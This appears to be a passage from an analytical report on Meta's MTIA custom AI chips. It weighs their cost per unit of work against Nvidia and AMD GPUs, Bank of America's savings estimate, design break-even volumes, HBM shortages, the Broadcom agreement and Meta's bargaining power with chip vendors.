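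Liao and colleagues attribute the modest gains on Nvidia GPUs to the maturity of Nvidia's library. But the gains over the workaround were even smaller on AMD GPUs, which by the same reasoning would mean AMD's library is more mature. Alternatively, KernelEvolve may have been worse at writing AMD kernels. One operation is not enough to compare ROCm with CUDA, but the result suggests that AMD's software was not the weak point here.

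Meta depends less on CUDA than it used to. It has over 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA, and the number of CUDA kernels has stopped growing. But Triton doesn't remove the differences between chips. Meta maintains its own version of the language with extra features. According to PyTorch, it takes continual work to bring in changes from the public version, which uses different designs in parts of the compiler.

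Meta would have to do some of this work even if it bought only Nvidia GPUs. Between the A100 and the H100, Nvidia changed how its GPUs move data and group threads, so programmers had to restructure their kernels to get the full benefit. MTIA adds to this work, particularly if new generations arrive every six months or so.

Other makers of custom chips are automating the same work. *NKI-Agent* (2026) describes a system for Amazon's Trainium chips in which Claude Opus 4.8 solved 77.3% of 150 kernel-writing tasks when it could compile, test and correct its code. In a single try without those tools, it solved 6%. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents developed at Google that write and tune kernels for TPUs, either with an engineer's guidance or on their own. Google has released them as open source.

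These tools make supporting a new chip less work, which helps MTIA and weakens one of Nvidia's main advantages. They also improve software for Nvidia's GPUs, so they do not necessarily close the performance gap. The larger of Meta's two published whole-model gains, 60% for Andromeda, was on Nvidia hardware.

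## Whether Meta's own chips cost less for the work they do

When a model can run on several makers' chips, Meta can choose among them on cost. In its March newsroom statement, Meta called MTIA "much more cost efficient" than general-purpose chips for the work MTIA is designed to do, but gave no figures. The best published evidence is that the MTIA 200 cut the cost of running ranking and recommendation models by an average of 44%. Meta has published no comparable figure for language models.

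### Performance per dollar and per watt

Performance per dollar is the useful work a chip does divided by its total cost of ownership (TCO). Turning the fraction over gives the cost of each unit of work:

Cost per unit of work = (purchase price ÷ years of working life + yearly power + yearly upkeep) ÷ useful work per year

Useful work might be tokens generated or advertisements scored in time. An idle chip does no useful work but still costs money. Performance per watt is the rate of useful work divided by the power the chip draws.

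The example below uses invented prices. Both chips do the same amount of work, last five years, and draw 1.5 kilowatts around the clock. Electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Cost per year | GPU bought for $30,000 | Custom chip bought for $18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchase price | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Electricity | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| Upkeep, space and cooling | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $8,050 | $5,650 |

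The custom chip costs 40% less than the GPU to buy but only 30% less to buy and run, because the running costs are the same. If the GPU does useful work 70% of the time, the custom chip has to do it at least 49% of the time, or its work costs more than the GPU's.

Electricity is a small part of these totals, so halving the GPU's power use would save only about 6.5%. Performance per watt matters more when a data centre has no spare electricity, because a chip that does 20% more work per watt then lets Meta do 20% more work in the same building.

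A chip that does less work per watt can still do more per dollar. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 for training Meta's recommendation models. The AMD GPU averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, but Meta runs it at a power limit of 1,000 watts, against 750 for the B200. At those limits, it does 24% less work per watt. However, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 250 watts costs only about $175 a year. If the AMD GPU were $900 cheaper to buy, the saving would cover the extra electricity for five years.

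AMD's GPUs needed a lot of tuning. Changes to the models and software made training on them up to 1.5 times as fast as when Meta's engineers first moved the models over directly from Nvidia GPUs. Zhang and colleagues give cost as one reason for using several makers' hardware, since Meta can switch to whichever is most economical as the market changes. To save money, MTIA therefore has to do the same work for less than the most economical suitable GPU, which may not be Nvidia's.

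### Song's efficiency argument

In March, Song attributed the saving to the fact that Meta does not build for the general market, saying, "We can cut out things we don't need." *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* quotes the remark, and Wallstreetcn's *Meta expands its self-developed chip product line* (2026) includes it in a summary of Bloomberg's report on the announcement.

In a September interview with Bloomberg, Song predicted that the new chips would run AI models more efficiently than Nvidia's, both per watt and per dollar, according to now財經. 杨 reports that Song was comparing them with the chips Nvidia ships now, and credited the advantage to Meta doing much of the engineering itself.

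The argument has four premises:

- A narrower chip can leave out parts that Meta doesn't need.
- Designing the chip in-house avoids part of a vendor's profit margin.
- Meta uses enough chips to recover the cost of designing them.
- The chips stay busy.

#### Leaving out unneeded parts

The MTIA 200's narrower design omits HBM and a fast network for linking many chips, both of which R&R inference could do without. Coburn and colleagues describe leaving out HBM as a way to reduce cost and power.

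Although Meta knew its own workloads, it also built circuits into the MTIA 200 that it then hardly used. The chip can skip some of the zeros in a model's parameters, which could double its arithmetic speed, but few of Meta's recommendation models have enough zeros in the right places to do this without losing accuracy. It can also compress parameters by up to 50%, but this works poorly on the 16-bit numbers that most of the models still use.

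A company can also buy a more specialised chip. AMD's custom GPU for Meta reportedly has a third of the standard version's memory, which Shilov writes could reduce its cost dramatically while making it less versatile. The savings from leaving parts out are therefore a reason to use specialised hardware, but not necessarily to design it in-house.

#### Avoiding a vendor's margin

Suppose a chip and its memory cost $10,000 to manufacture. A GPU vendor that sells it for $30,000 keeps $20,000 for research, software and profit. If Meta designs a similar chip and pays its partners $8,000 on top of the manufacturing cost, it pays $18,000 in total.

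Meta doesn't save the full $12,000 difference, because it has to pay for design and software itself. A GPU vendor spreads those costs over all its customers, while Meta can spread them only over its own chips. AMD's share warrant also lowers what Meta effectively pays for GPUs, so the vendor margin Meta can avoid by building its own chips is smaller than the one implied by list prices.

Broadcom, which helps design the MTIA chips, also earns a margin on them. Buying the start-up Rivos gave Meta the means to manage manufacturing and testing without such a partner. Ma and colleagues question whether that was worth more than $2.5 billion, since they estimate that Meta could have built a team to do this work for perhaps $100 million a year or more. They also report that about 30% of the Rivos engineers who joined Meta have since been laid off.

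### The 44% saving on the MTIA 200

Coburn and colleagues report that, for the models Meta had put into production on the MTIA 200, the chip reduced total cost of ownership (TCO) by an average of 44% compared with GPUs. They give separate results for nine of these models, five simple and four complex. In the table, 1 means equal to the GPU. The savings in the last column follow from the performance per dollar.

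| Model | Million operations per prediction | Performance per watt | Performance per dollar | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 1 | 15 | 1.21 | 2.02 | 50% |
| Simple 2 | 50 | 0.91 | 1.52 | 34% |
| Simple 3 | 57 | 0.90 | 1.53 | 35% |
| Simple 4 | 91 | 1.01 | 1.68 | 40% |
| Simple 5 | 105 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 52% |
| Complex 1 | 480 | 1.06 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Complex 2 | 600 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 25% |
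| Complex 3 | 940 | 1.02 | 1.70 | 41% |
| Complex 4 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 28% |

The nine savings average 39%. The published 44% may cover more models or give more weight to those that use the most chips.

All nine models cost less to run on the MTIA 200 than on the GPU, but four did less work per watt, and average performance per watt was almost identical on the two chips. The saving therefore came from cheaper hardware rather than lower power use. For every model, performance per dollar relative to the GPU was about 1.7 times performance per watt relative to the GPU, so an MTIA system cost roughly 40% less than a GPU system per watt used.

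This makes the per-watt part of Song's September claim more ambitious than the rest. Coburn and colleagues write that an in-house chip can beat GPUs on cost more easily than on power, because GPU makers have spent much longer reducing power use.

#### The GPU baseline

Coburn and colleagues do not name the GPU they compared with MTIA. It may have been an Nvidia H100, because Meta built both the GPU and MTIA servers on Grand Teton, a platform it also used for the H100. A 44% saving would mean much less against an older GPU. Meta also left the GPU unnamed in its comparison for the MTIA 100. SemiAnalysis asked around and concluded that that GPU was apparently from Nvidia's Ampere generation, although the newer Hopper GPUs were already available.

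The paper's testing method is a strength. Meta's engineers split live traffic between MTIA chips and GPUs in the same data centre regions, and compared efficiency, advertising revenue, response times and prediction accuracy. The results also include the 10–15% of throughput that the MTIA 200 loses to error correction.

#### Keeping small chips busy

The MTIA 200's advantage was greater in live use than in tests that replayed recorded traffic, with performance per dollar and per watt 5–90% better. This was partly because small chips waste less capacity. Meta assigns whole accelerators to a model, so if a model needed the computing power of 1.3 GPUs at its peak, Meta would have to give it two and would use only 65% of their capacity. Three MTIA 200s do about as much work as one GPU, so four would be enough for the same model, and Meta would use 98% of their capacity.

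Meta's control over the chip also helped make it more efficient. Tests on about 3,000 chips showed that Meta could safely raise the clock speed from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz, which increased throughput by 5–20%. After six months of production use, Meta reduced the power it set aside for each rack by nearly 40%, so it could run more racks on the same electricity supply. Its engineers also released 23 updates to the chip's low-level software across the fleet in 2024, compared with one or two a year for the GPUs it buys. These improvements fit Song's explanation that the efficiency comes from Meta's own engineering.

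#### What it took to get the saving

One of Meta's five most important recommendation models initially did half as much work per dollar on the MTIA 200 as on GPUs, and eight months later it did 1.8 times as much. The table gives 1.7 for what appears to be the same model. During those eight months, Meta's engineers also made the model almost seven times as complex.

Meta's engineers combined operations to reduce memory traffic and delayed copying each user's data until the model needed it, which raised throughput by 17%. They also merged two sets of table lookups into one job. The slowest 1% of requests then took at least 86 milliseconds, down from at least 99, so the chip could handle more requests within its 100-millisecond limit.

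The engineers had to reject one proposed improvement to the model because it needed more data than the chip's fast SRAM could hold, which would have cut throughput by 90%. They got a similar gain in accuracy by adding two layers that did fit. In other cases, people who design models for MTIA may have to give up ideas that would run well on a GPU, a drawback that TCO doesn't measure.

Meta could justify this effort because the model brings in a significant share of its advertising revenue. Engineers had spent less effort on the two complex models with the smallest savings than on the most heavily tuned one. Automatic tuning has since replaced some of the manual work, but Meta has too many small and medium-sized models for engineers to tune each by hand.

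### Why language models may save less

Much of the MTIA 200's cost advantage came from features that the newer chips don't have. The MTIA 200 didn't need HBM, but language models need it, so Meta now has to pay for it as Nvidia and AMD do.

The newer chips are also much larger. An MTIA 450's power limit is more than 16 times that of an MTIA 200. Meta can still divide a rack among several models, but only in bigger pieces. A few very heavily used language models could keep whole racks busy. Smaller models would benefit less from the new chips than they did from the MTIA 200.

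GPUs are also stronger competitors for language models than for R&R models. R&R models have an unusual mix of huge tables and small calculations, so GPUs had clear weaknesses that a chip designed for R&R could exploit. Language models are among the most important workloads for Nvidia and AMD, and both companies design hardware and software for them. If GPUs are still less economical for inference, as Meta argues, a chip designed for inference could be cheaper, but the MTIA 200 results can't show by how much.

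Whether the MTIA 300 costs less for the work it does is also unclear, because Meta has published its communication speed but not its cost. If 30% of training time had gone to communication that could not overlap with other work, the 3.9-fold improvement Meta measured would shorten training by 22%. At the same yearly cost per accelerator, training would also cost 22% less. The MTIA 300 has one CPU per accelerator, according to Meta, while a Vera Rubin rack has one for every two GPUs. The extra CPUs are useful for training R&R models but add to the system's cost.

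### Bank of America's $8.5 billion estimate

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips instead of buying them from others. The bank's assumptions, according to Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*, are these:

- Meta adds 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own data centre capacity in 2027, at a total cost of about $200 billion.
- Chips make up 60% of that cost.
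- Meta's chips cost about 40% less than equivalent chips from other companies.

Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the estimated saving, but it actually gives $48 billion:

$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion

Meta would save this much if it used only MTIA chips in the new capacity. A saving of $8.5 billion implies that MTIA would provide about 18% of that capacity, or roughly 1 gigawatt. The bank may well have assumed that amount, because Song had just announced a commitment of more than 1 gigawatt.

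With 5.5 gigawatts of new capacity, the bank's figures put the chips at about $22 billion per gigawatt. The saving then depends on how many MTIA chips Meta installs during the year and how much cheaper they are:

| Price advantage of MTIA | 0.5 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.2 billion | $4.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 40% | $4.4 billion | $8.7 billion | $17.5 billion |
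| 50% | $5.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $21.8 billion |

The 50% row matches a claim by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost. Broadcom earns money from custom chips, so Tan has an interest in saying this. The bank's 40% is close to the saving on the MTIA 200, but that saving came from a different kind of chip doing different work. The MTIA 200 saving also covered the full cost of ownership, while the bank's figure seems to compare only chip prices.

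Total savings for 2027 could be lower because Astrid will reach data centres only at the end of the year, and most of its savings would come later. If Meta could buy AMD equipment at about $17 billion per gigawatt, a 40% discount would also save less, nearly $7 billion per gigawatt instead of $8.7 billion.

Even if the estimate is right, $8.5 billion is only about 4% of the $200 billion the bank expects the new capacity to cost. Meta would still spend most of its chip budget on other companies' products.

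### How many chips pay for a design

A custom chip saves money overall only after Meta has recovered the cost of designing it:

Break-even number of chips = design cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design and each unit saves $5,000 over its working life. Meta would need 200,000 units to break even. A company that needed only 20,000 would save $100 million on hardware but lose $900 million overall, which is why few companies design their own AI chips.

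Meta's planned volume is well above 200,000 chips. At the 2 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier, 1 gigawatt is about 500,000 chips. In this example they would save $2.5 billion, or $1.5 billion after the design cost. Bank of America's estimate implies a much larger saving of about $17,000 per chip, at which Meta would break even at about 59,000 chips.

The result is sensitive to both figures. Meta has not published what it spends on designing MTIA, so the table includes a case that also counts the $2.5 billion Meta paid for Rivos as a cost of the chips.

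| Saving per chip | Chips needed for a $1 billion design | Chips needed with Rivos included |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 350,000 |
| $17,000 | 59,000 | 206,000 |

The savings from Meta's successful chips have to cover the cost of its unsuccessful projects, including the cancelled Olympus, and of continuing work on compilers, kernels and debugging tools. It would be unfair to charge the whole cost of Rivos to one generation of chips, particularly since Meta plans to use Rivos technology in a later design.

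The saving has to be calculated for equal amounts of work. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and a custom chip costs $15,000 but does 60% as much work. The custom chip replaces $18,000 worth of GPU, so it saves $3,000, not $15,000, and the number of chips needed to break even rises to 333,000. The MTIA 200 is an extreme case because replacing one GPU takes three of them. If each GPU replaced saved $5,000, Meta would need 600,000 MTIA 200s to recover $1 billion. It had installed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips by March, but that may or may not have been enough.

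Each new generation of chips also adds design costs. Meta limits these by reusing chiplets and racks, and argues that the chips' benefits can offset the resources it spends on them. It has not published figures that would let outsiders check that claim.

### Competing with the GPUs of 2027

When Meta announced the MTIA 450 in March 2026, it described the chip's memory bandwidth as "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products." But Meta will use the chip mostly in 2027 and later, when it can buy newer GPUs. Song's September comparison was also with Nvidia's products at the time, and neither 杨 nor now財經 names a specific product.

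Against GPUs that Meta already uses, the claim about efficiency per watt is plausible for generating text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues give the bandwidth and power limits of two of these GPUs, and dividing one by the other allows a rough comparison with MTIA:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power limit (watts) | Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
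| Nvidia B200, as Meta runs it | 8 | 750 | 10.7 |
| Nvidia B200, standard setting | 8 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| AMD MI350X | 8 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| MTIA 400 | 9.2 | 1,200 | 7.7 |
| MTIA 450 | 18.4 | 1,400 | 13.1 |
| MTIA 500 | 27.6 | 1,700 | 16.2 |

The MTIA 450 has 23% more bandwidth per watt than the B200 at the setting Meta uses, and 64% more than the B200 at its standard setting. The MTIA 400 has no such advantage. These figures are based on the chips' ratings, not on measurements of tokens generated, and they exclude the power used by CPUs and switches.

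The B200 is the wrong comparison for 2027, however, because Meta is already buying Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. A newer GPU would need only 23% more bandwidth per watt than Meta's B200s to match the MTIA 450. A newer GPU could also reduce or eliminate any cost saving. Suppose the MTIA 450 does a given amount of work for 40% less than the GPU that Song had in mind. Meta's saving would shrink to 22% if a newer GPU did 30% more work per dollar than that one, and would disappear if it did 67% more.

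The MTIA 450's performance now looks fairly certain. 杨 reports that the first 12 chips performed within 2–3% of Meta's simulations, and that Song saw no obvious design flaws. Meta still expected to spend several months on debugging and tuning while TSMC increased production. These results are weak evidence about the cost of each finished chip, which also depends on the share TSMC can make without defects and on the price of HBM.

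Outsiders can't easily check Meta's claims, because Meta does not sell MTIA chips. The published performance figures come from Meta, and *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* points out that the company has published no dollar figure for savings. Ma and colleagues describe Meta's plans to sell computing power to other companies. If Meta goes ahead and customers can rent MTIA chips, they could run their own models on them and compare the cost with GPUs.

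Until then, Meta's decision to deploy more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips is indirect evidence that it expects them to save money. Ma and colleagues report that Meta chooses hardware largely by comparing the TCO of Nvidia, AMD and MTIA systems for each kind of work. They also report that Meta customised its H100 servers with extra switches and storage, partly to save the progress of training runs, but that model teams used the storage far less than Meta expected. They conclude that the custom servers had a higher TCO than the standard ones, which is a reason not to rely too much on Meta's comparisons.

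## Supply security and bargaining power

Meta might want its own chips even if they cost as much as GPUs, because they are another source of accelerators. Song told CNBC in March that MTIA makes Meta's chip supply more varied, protects the company from price changes and gives it leverage over vendors. These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose Meta needs 100 accelerators and plans on 70 GPUs and 30 MTIA chips, all at the same price:

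- More sources of supply: the GPU vendor delivers six months late, and Meta has 30 accelerators in the meantime instead of none.
- Protection from price changes: the vendor raises its price by 20%, and Meta's total bill rises by only 14%.
- Leverage: the vendor raises its price by only 10%, because it fears that Meta would otherwise replace some GPUs with MTIA chips.

Unlike supply security, bargaining power depends on the vendor changing its behaviour. A company can therefore have a secure supply without any bargaining power. It can also win a discount by threatening to use a chip that it never puts into production.

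### Factories and memory that MTIA shares with GPUs

MTIA chips and GPUs go through much the same manufacturing steps. TSMC makes the processor dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron stack memory dies to make HBM. These three companies produce nearly all of the world's advanced memory, according to *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026). A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and the HBM on a shared base, with wiring fine enough for thousands of connections between them. TSMC also does much of this packaging, using a process called CoWoS.

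The scarcest input limits the number of finished chips:

Finished accelerators = the smallest of the numbers that processor dies, HBM and packaging capacity each allow

If there are dies for 500,000 chips and packaging for 450,000, but HBM for only 300,000, the factories can finish 300,000 chips. A new design doesn't raise that number unless it uses less of the scarce input. Whether MTIA makes Meta's supply safer therefore depends on what goes wrong:

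| Problem | Bought GPUs | MTIA chips | Does having both help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia finds a fault in a new GPU | Late | Unaffected | Yes |
| Meta finds a fault in a new MTIA chip | Unaffected | Late | Yes |
| Broadcom falls behind on MTIA | Unaffected | Late | Yes |
| TSMC loses production | Fewer | Fewer | Little |
| HBM runs short | Fewer | Fewer | Only if Meta has its own claim on memory |

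Meta's MTIA 300 and AMD's MI450 do not compete for exactly the same production lines at TSMC. The MTIA 300's compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process, while Ma and colleagues report that the MI450 uses a 2-nanometre one. A shortage on one line might not affect the other, but an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan could stop both. According to ABI Research, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, warned in February that tight supply chains could affect the timing of AMD's shipments to Meta.

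Meta's older chips avoided more of these bottlenecks. In 2024 Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at Forrester, argued that big technology companies could make their less powerful in-house chips on less specialised production lines, with shorter waits than for Nvidia's best GPUs (Sloan, 2024, *Meta and Google announce new in-house AI chips*). His argument fitted the MTIA 200, which has no HBM. Meta gave up much of this advantage when it added HBM to later chips.

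### The HBM shortage in late 2026

Song told CNBC in March that Meta was worried about HBM but had secured enough for the chips it planned to build. Paul, Cherney and Nellis (2026), reporting on an internal memo for Reuters in July, write that Meta had signed multi-year supply agreements, including one with Samsung for memory chips. This offers some support for Song's claim, but they do not specify whether the Samsung agreement covers HBM or only the ordinary memory used in servers.

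The market has since become very tight. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that the company had long-term agreements with 14 customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier. Those agreements already took up more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including orders still under negotiation, its output is effectively sold out through 2029. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027, and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory, according to Faisal.

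Large buyers have reserved much of this supply years ahead. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes three-to-five-year contracts between memory makers and the big AI and cloud companies. Even buyers with an allocation usually get only 60–70% of the memory they wanted, according to industry estimates relayed by 鲍 in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄*. Meta probably gets a larger share than the average buyer, because memory makers give cloud and AI companies priority and phone and PC makers bear more of the cuts.

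At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a gigawatt of MTIA 450s is about 500,000 chips, which need 144 million gigabytes of HBM. If Meta got only 65% of that memory, it could complete only 325,000 chips, however many processor dies TSMC delivered. The MTIA 500, due at the end of 2027, needs even more memory per chip. The chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, expects the worst memory shortage ever that year.

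Song's assurance covered Meta's plans as of March. By September, Song expected Meta to deploy its chips faster after the first gigawatt, and any memory beyond what Meta has reserved would have to come from suppliers with little left to sell.

MTIA can still help Meta get a larger share of the available HBM. When Meta buys GPUs, it relies on the memory that Nvidia and AMD have reserved. A memory contract for MTIA gives Meta a separate claim. Because the contract doesn't increase the total supply, any extra HBM Meta gets leaves less for buyers without such contracts.

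Lowering a chip's memory requirements can also ease a shortage. Nvidia cut the HBM bandwidth of its Vera Rubin system by 13% so that more of the memory makers' output would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies. Meta could do the same with MTIA, but it would lose some of the speed it designed the newer chips to provide. AMD's custom GPU for Meta reportedly uses 288 gigabytes less HBM than the standard version, the same amount that one MTIA 450 needs. Meta can't simply transfer that memory to MTIA, because it would come out of AMD's supply and the two chips may need different generations of HBM. Still, the comparison suggests that removing memory a model doesn't need can ease a shortage more than adding another chip design that needs just as much.

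### Protection from price changes

MTIA protects Meta if Nvidia or AMD raises its profit margin. It protects Meta much less against higher memory prices, which raise the cost of every maker's accelerators. Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could more than double that year because of demand for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the higher production cost of the newest HBM and the long-term contracts that tie up capacity.

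The earlier example compared a $30,000 GPU with an $18,000 custom chip, each of which cost $10,000 to manufacture. Suppose $4,000 of that cost is HBM, and the price of HBM doubles. The effect on Meta depends on what the GPU vendor does:

| GPU vendor's response | GPU price | Custom chip price | Custom chip's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $30,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Absorbs the extra cost | $30,000 | $22,000 | $8,000 |
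| Passes on the extra cost | $34,000 | $22,000 | $12,000 |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $42,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |

The custom chip's cost rises by $4,000 in every case, and Meta has to pay the increase. A vendor could absorb it on the chips it sells instead of passing it on to customers, but has little reason to if it has plenty of buyers. MTIA would therefore probably keep its advantage during a shortage, though Meta's total bill would still rise.

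The memory makers are also well placed to take part of what Meta saves by avoiding a GPU vendor's margin. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80%. A long-term contract with a fixed or capped price could protect Meta from further increases in memory prices. If Meta buys the HBM for MTIA itself, it can use such a contract for its own accelerators, whereas the price of a GPU depends on the vendor's memory contracts.

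### The Broadcom agreement

Broadcom was already helping Meta design MTIA when the companies expanded their partnership on 14 April 2026. Meta described an agreement to develop several generations of the chips together:

- **Scope:** Broadcom works on chip design, advanced packaging and networking. The partnership uses its XPU platform, a set of technology for building custom accelerators, and its Ethernet equipment connects Meta's computing clusters.
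- **Volume:** Meta's initial commitment is for more than 1 gigawatt, as the start of a rollout of several gigawatts.
- **Term:** The agreement runs to 2029.
- **Hock Tan's role:** Broadcom's chief executive leaves Meta's board after two years and becomes an adviser on its custom chips.

The commitment of more than 1 gigawatt is probably the one Song described in September, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Meta has not announced what it will pay Broadcom.

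#### Dependence on Broadcom

The agreement makes Meta less dependent on Nvidia and AMD but more dependent on Broadcom. If Broadcom fell behind, Meta could run many of its models on GPUs, but it would have trouble replacing Broadcom on a nearly finished chip. Another partner might have to redo parts of the physical design, the packaging and the tests.

Meta has more control over MTIA than over a GPU. It developed the chip's architecture and much of its software, so it could take a later generation to another design company, which an Nvidia customer can't do with Nvidia's GPUs. Meta therefore depends heavily on Broadcom for the chips now in development but less for designs several years away, although the term of their agreement makes an early break less likely.

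Broadcom also has to supply larger customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that eight days before Meta's announcement, Anthropic said it had arranged with Google and Broadcom to get 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027, up to three and a half times Meta's initial commitment. Google relied on Broadcom to help develop those chips, so Meta's use of TPUs does little to reduce its dependence on Broadcom.

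A reputation for changing its mind may lower Meta's priority with suppliers. Ma and colleagues report that suppliers lose faith when Meta awards them work on a design and later cancels it, and that some prefer to concentrate on Amazon's or Google's chips. If so, cancelling Olympus may have lost Meta some suppliers' confidence as well as the money it spent on the chip.

Meta added Broadcom switches to its H100 servers partly so that it could use network cards from companies other than Nvidia. But according to Ma and colleagues, changing suppliers was never realistic because Meta's software still relied on Nvidia's version of the networking protocol. They conclude that Meta ended up relying more on Broadcom and no less on Nvidia's networking equipment.

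Tan's new role also calls for some caution, because Tan still advises Meta on its custom chip plans and Broadcom earns more if Meta makes more custom chips. Leaving Meta's board did remove an obvious conflict of interest, since Tan was helping to govern a company that buys from Broadcom.

#### Other design partners

Meta may be spreading the design work among more companies. In 2025, Wccftech relayed a report that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek would develop Arke. Later accounts name Broadcom as Meta's design partner on the chip, and it isn't clear how much of the work, if any, MediaTek did. Industry sources cited in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) expect Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain Meta's main partners on AI chips, with Arm and MediaTek also involved.

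If Meta can give the next design to MediaTek or Qualcomm, Broadcom has a reason to keep its price down. Meta could also have the engineers who came with Rivos manage manufacturing and testing in-house instead of relying on Broadcom. But neither option reduces Meta's dependence on TSMC as long as TSMC makes the dies.

### Leverage over Nvidia and AMD

In 2024, before Meta introduced its current range of chips, Edward Wilford, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, told Fortune that the chip Meta had then "gives them a bargaining tool with Nvidia". Meta's chips can lower the price it pays for GPUs only if it can use them in place of a large number of GPUs and the vendor has no other buyer willing to pay full price.

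Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a GPU and Meta can do the same work on MTIA for $20,000. If Meta could get as many MTIA chips as it wanted, Nvidia would have to cut its price towards $20,000 or lose the order. But if Meta is already installing every MTIA chip it can get and still needs more capacity, its alternative to buying another GPU is to go without. Nvidia then loses nothing by refusing a discount if another customer will pay $30,000 for that GPU.

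Meta seems to be much closer to that second position. It has committed to a little over 1 gigawatt of MTIA chips, while the earlier estimate puts February's Nvidia order at 4 gigawatts or more. Its own chips also can't replace GPUs for training large language models. Tech Brew (2026) points out that news of Meta cancelling Olympus came out around the time it signed deals with Nvidia, AMD and Google. Meta therefore had little prospect of soon replacing training GPUs with its own chip when it negotiated with Nvidia, and AMD and Google were more credible alternatives.

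#### The terms Meta obtained

Nvidia's prices for Meta are not public, so there is no direct evidence of a discount. Nvidia did make the Ariel version of its GB200 system for Meta, but this was a modest concession. Ma and colleagues report that Nvidia only had to leave one GPU off its standard board.

AMD gave up much more. Besides the share warrant, Meta gets custom versions of the MI450 and its successors, and a say in how AMD designs them. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said Meta committed to AMD partly because it could specify more closely what it needs.

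The size of Meta's order can explain these terms even if MTIA gave Meta no leverage. AMD's sales in 2025 were $34.6 billion, so one gigawatt at $17 billion would be worth about half a year's revenue. AMD also wants to catch up with Nvidia, and ABI Research points out that work on AMD's ROCm software for Meta will largely carry over to other customers.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD is the best comparison. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a similar warrant for 160 million shares at one cent each. OpenAI was not yet running its own chips, so AMD was evidently willing to offer such terms to a very large customer without that alternative. Meta's warrant is therefore weak evidence that MTIA gives Meta leverage.

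MTIA may have helped more with AMD's custom GPU for Meta. From building their own chips, Meta's engineers know which parts of a chip recommendation models don't need and roughly what those parts cost, so they can ask AMD for specific changes even if AMD doesn't believe Meta would replace AMD's GPUs with MTIA.

#### Buying everything available

Meta may simply be buying all the computing power it can get. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) reports that Meta contracted more than 5 gigawatts of cloud computing and colocation (rented space and power in other companies' data centres) in the first half of 2026. Meta is also ordering chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google and building its own. Some of those chips will go into the rented space, so the rented capacity and the chip capacity partly overlap, but Meta doesn't appear to be using competition between vendors to get better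 terms.

The October agreement with Nvidia also fits this reading. Meta had its first working Arke chips by then, but it planned to use more Nvidia systems, and Muse still needed more computing power than Meta had. A smaller GPU order or a lower price after Meta moved work to MTIA would be clear evidence of leverage, but neither has been made public.

MTIA could become a better bargaining tool if the shortage ends. GPU vendors would then have unsold chips, and Meta could delay a purchase without its services running short of capacity. But if demand fell, Meta would still have its own commitments, including more than a gigawatt of MTIA chips and any fixed purchases in its memory contracts. It would have to use or pay for those before it gained much from cheaper GPUs.

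### Why Meta wants to keep its options open

Song gave CNBC another reason for the GPU deals, arguing that AI workloads are changing so quickly that Meta benefits from having several kinds of hardware to choose from. This explains the purchases even if Meta was not seeking leverage. Meta (2026) made a similar case when it announced the AMD deal, writing that a wider range of partners and technology would make its infrastructure "more resilient and flexible". Janardhan told reporters that at Meta's scale "there's a place for all three", meaning Nvidia, AMD and MTIA.

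Suppose researchers invent a kind of model that runs half as fast as current models on MTIA but just as fast on GPUs. If Meta had only MTIA chips, it would lose half its capacity for the new model. If MTIA provided 40% of its capacity and GPUs the rest, it would lose 20%. Part of the higher price Meta pays for GPUs is therefore insurance against changes in model design. This insurance is most valuable when Meta has to choose hardware years before it knows which models it will run.

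The AMD agreement also resembles a financial option in some ways, because Meta may be able to buy less than the full 6 gigawatts if its needs change. The companies have not published the minimum it must buy.

However, using several kinds of chip makes operations harder. Adopting the latest GPUs across Meta "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time", according to the July memo reported by Paul and colleagues. Each additional kind of chip needs its own kernels, tests and spare parts, and idle chips of one kind can't always take over work from another.

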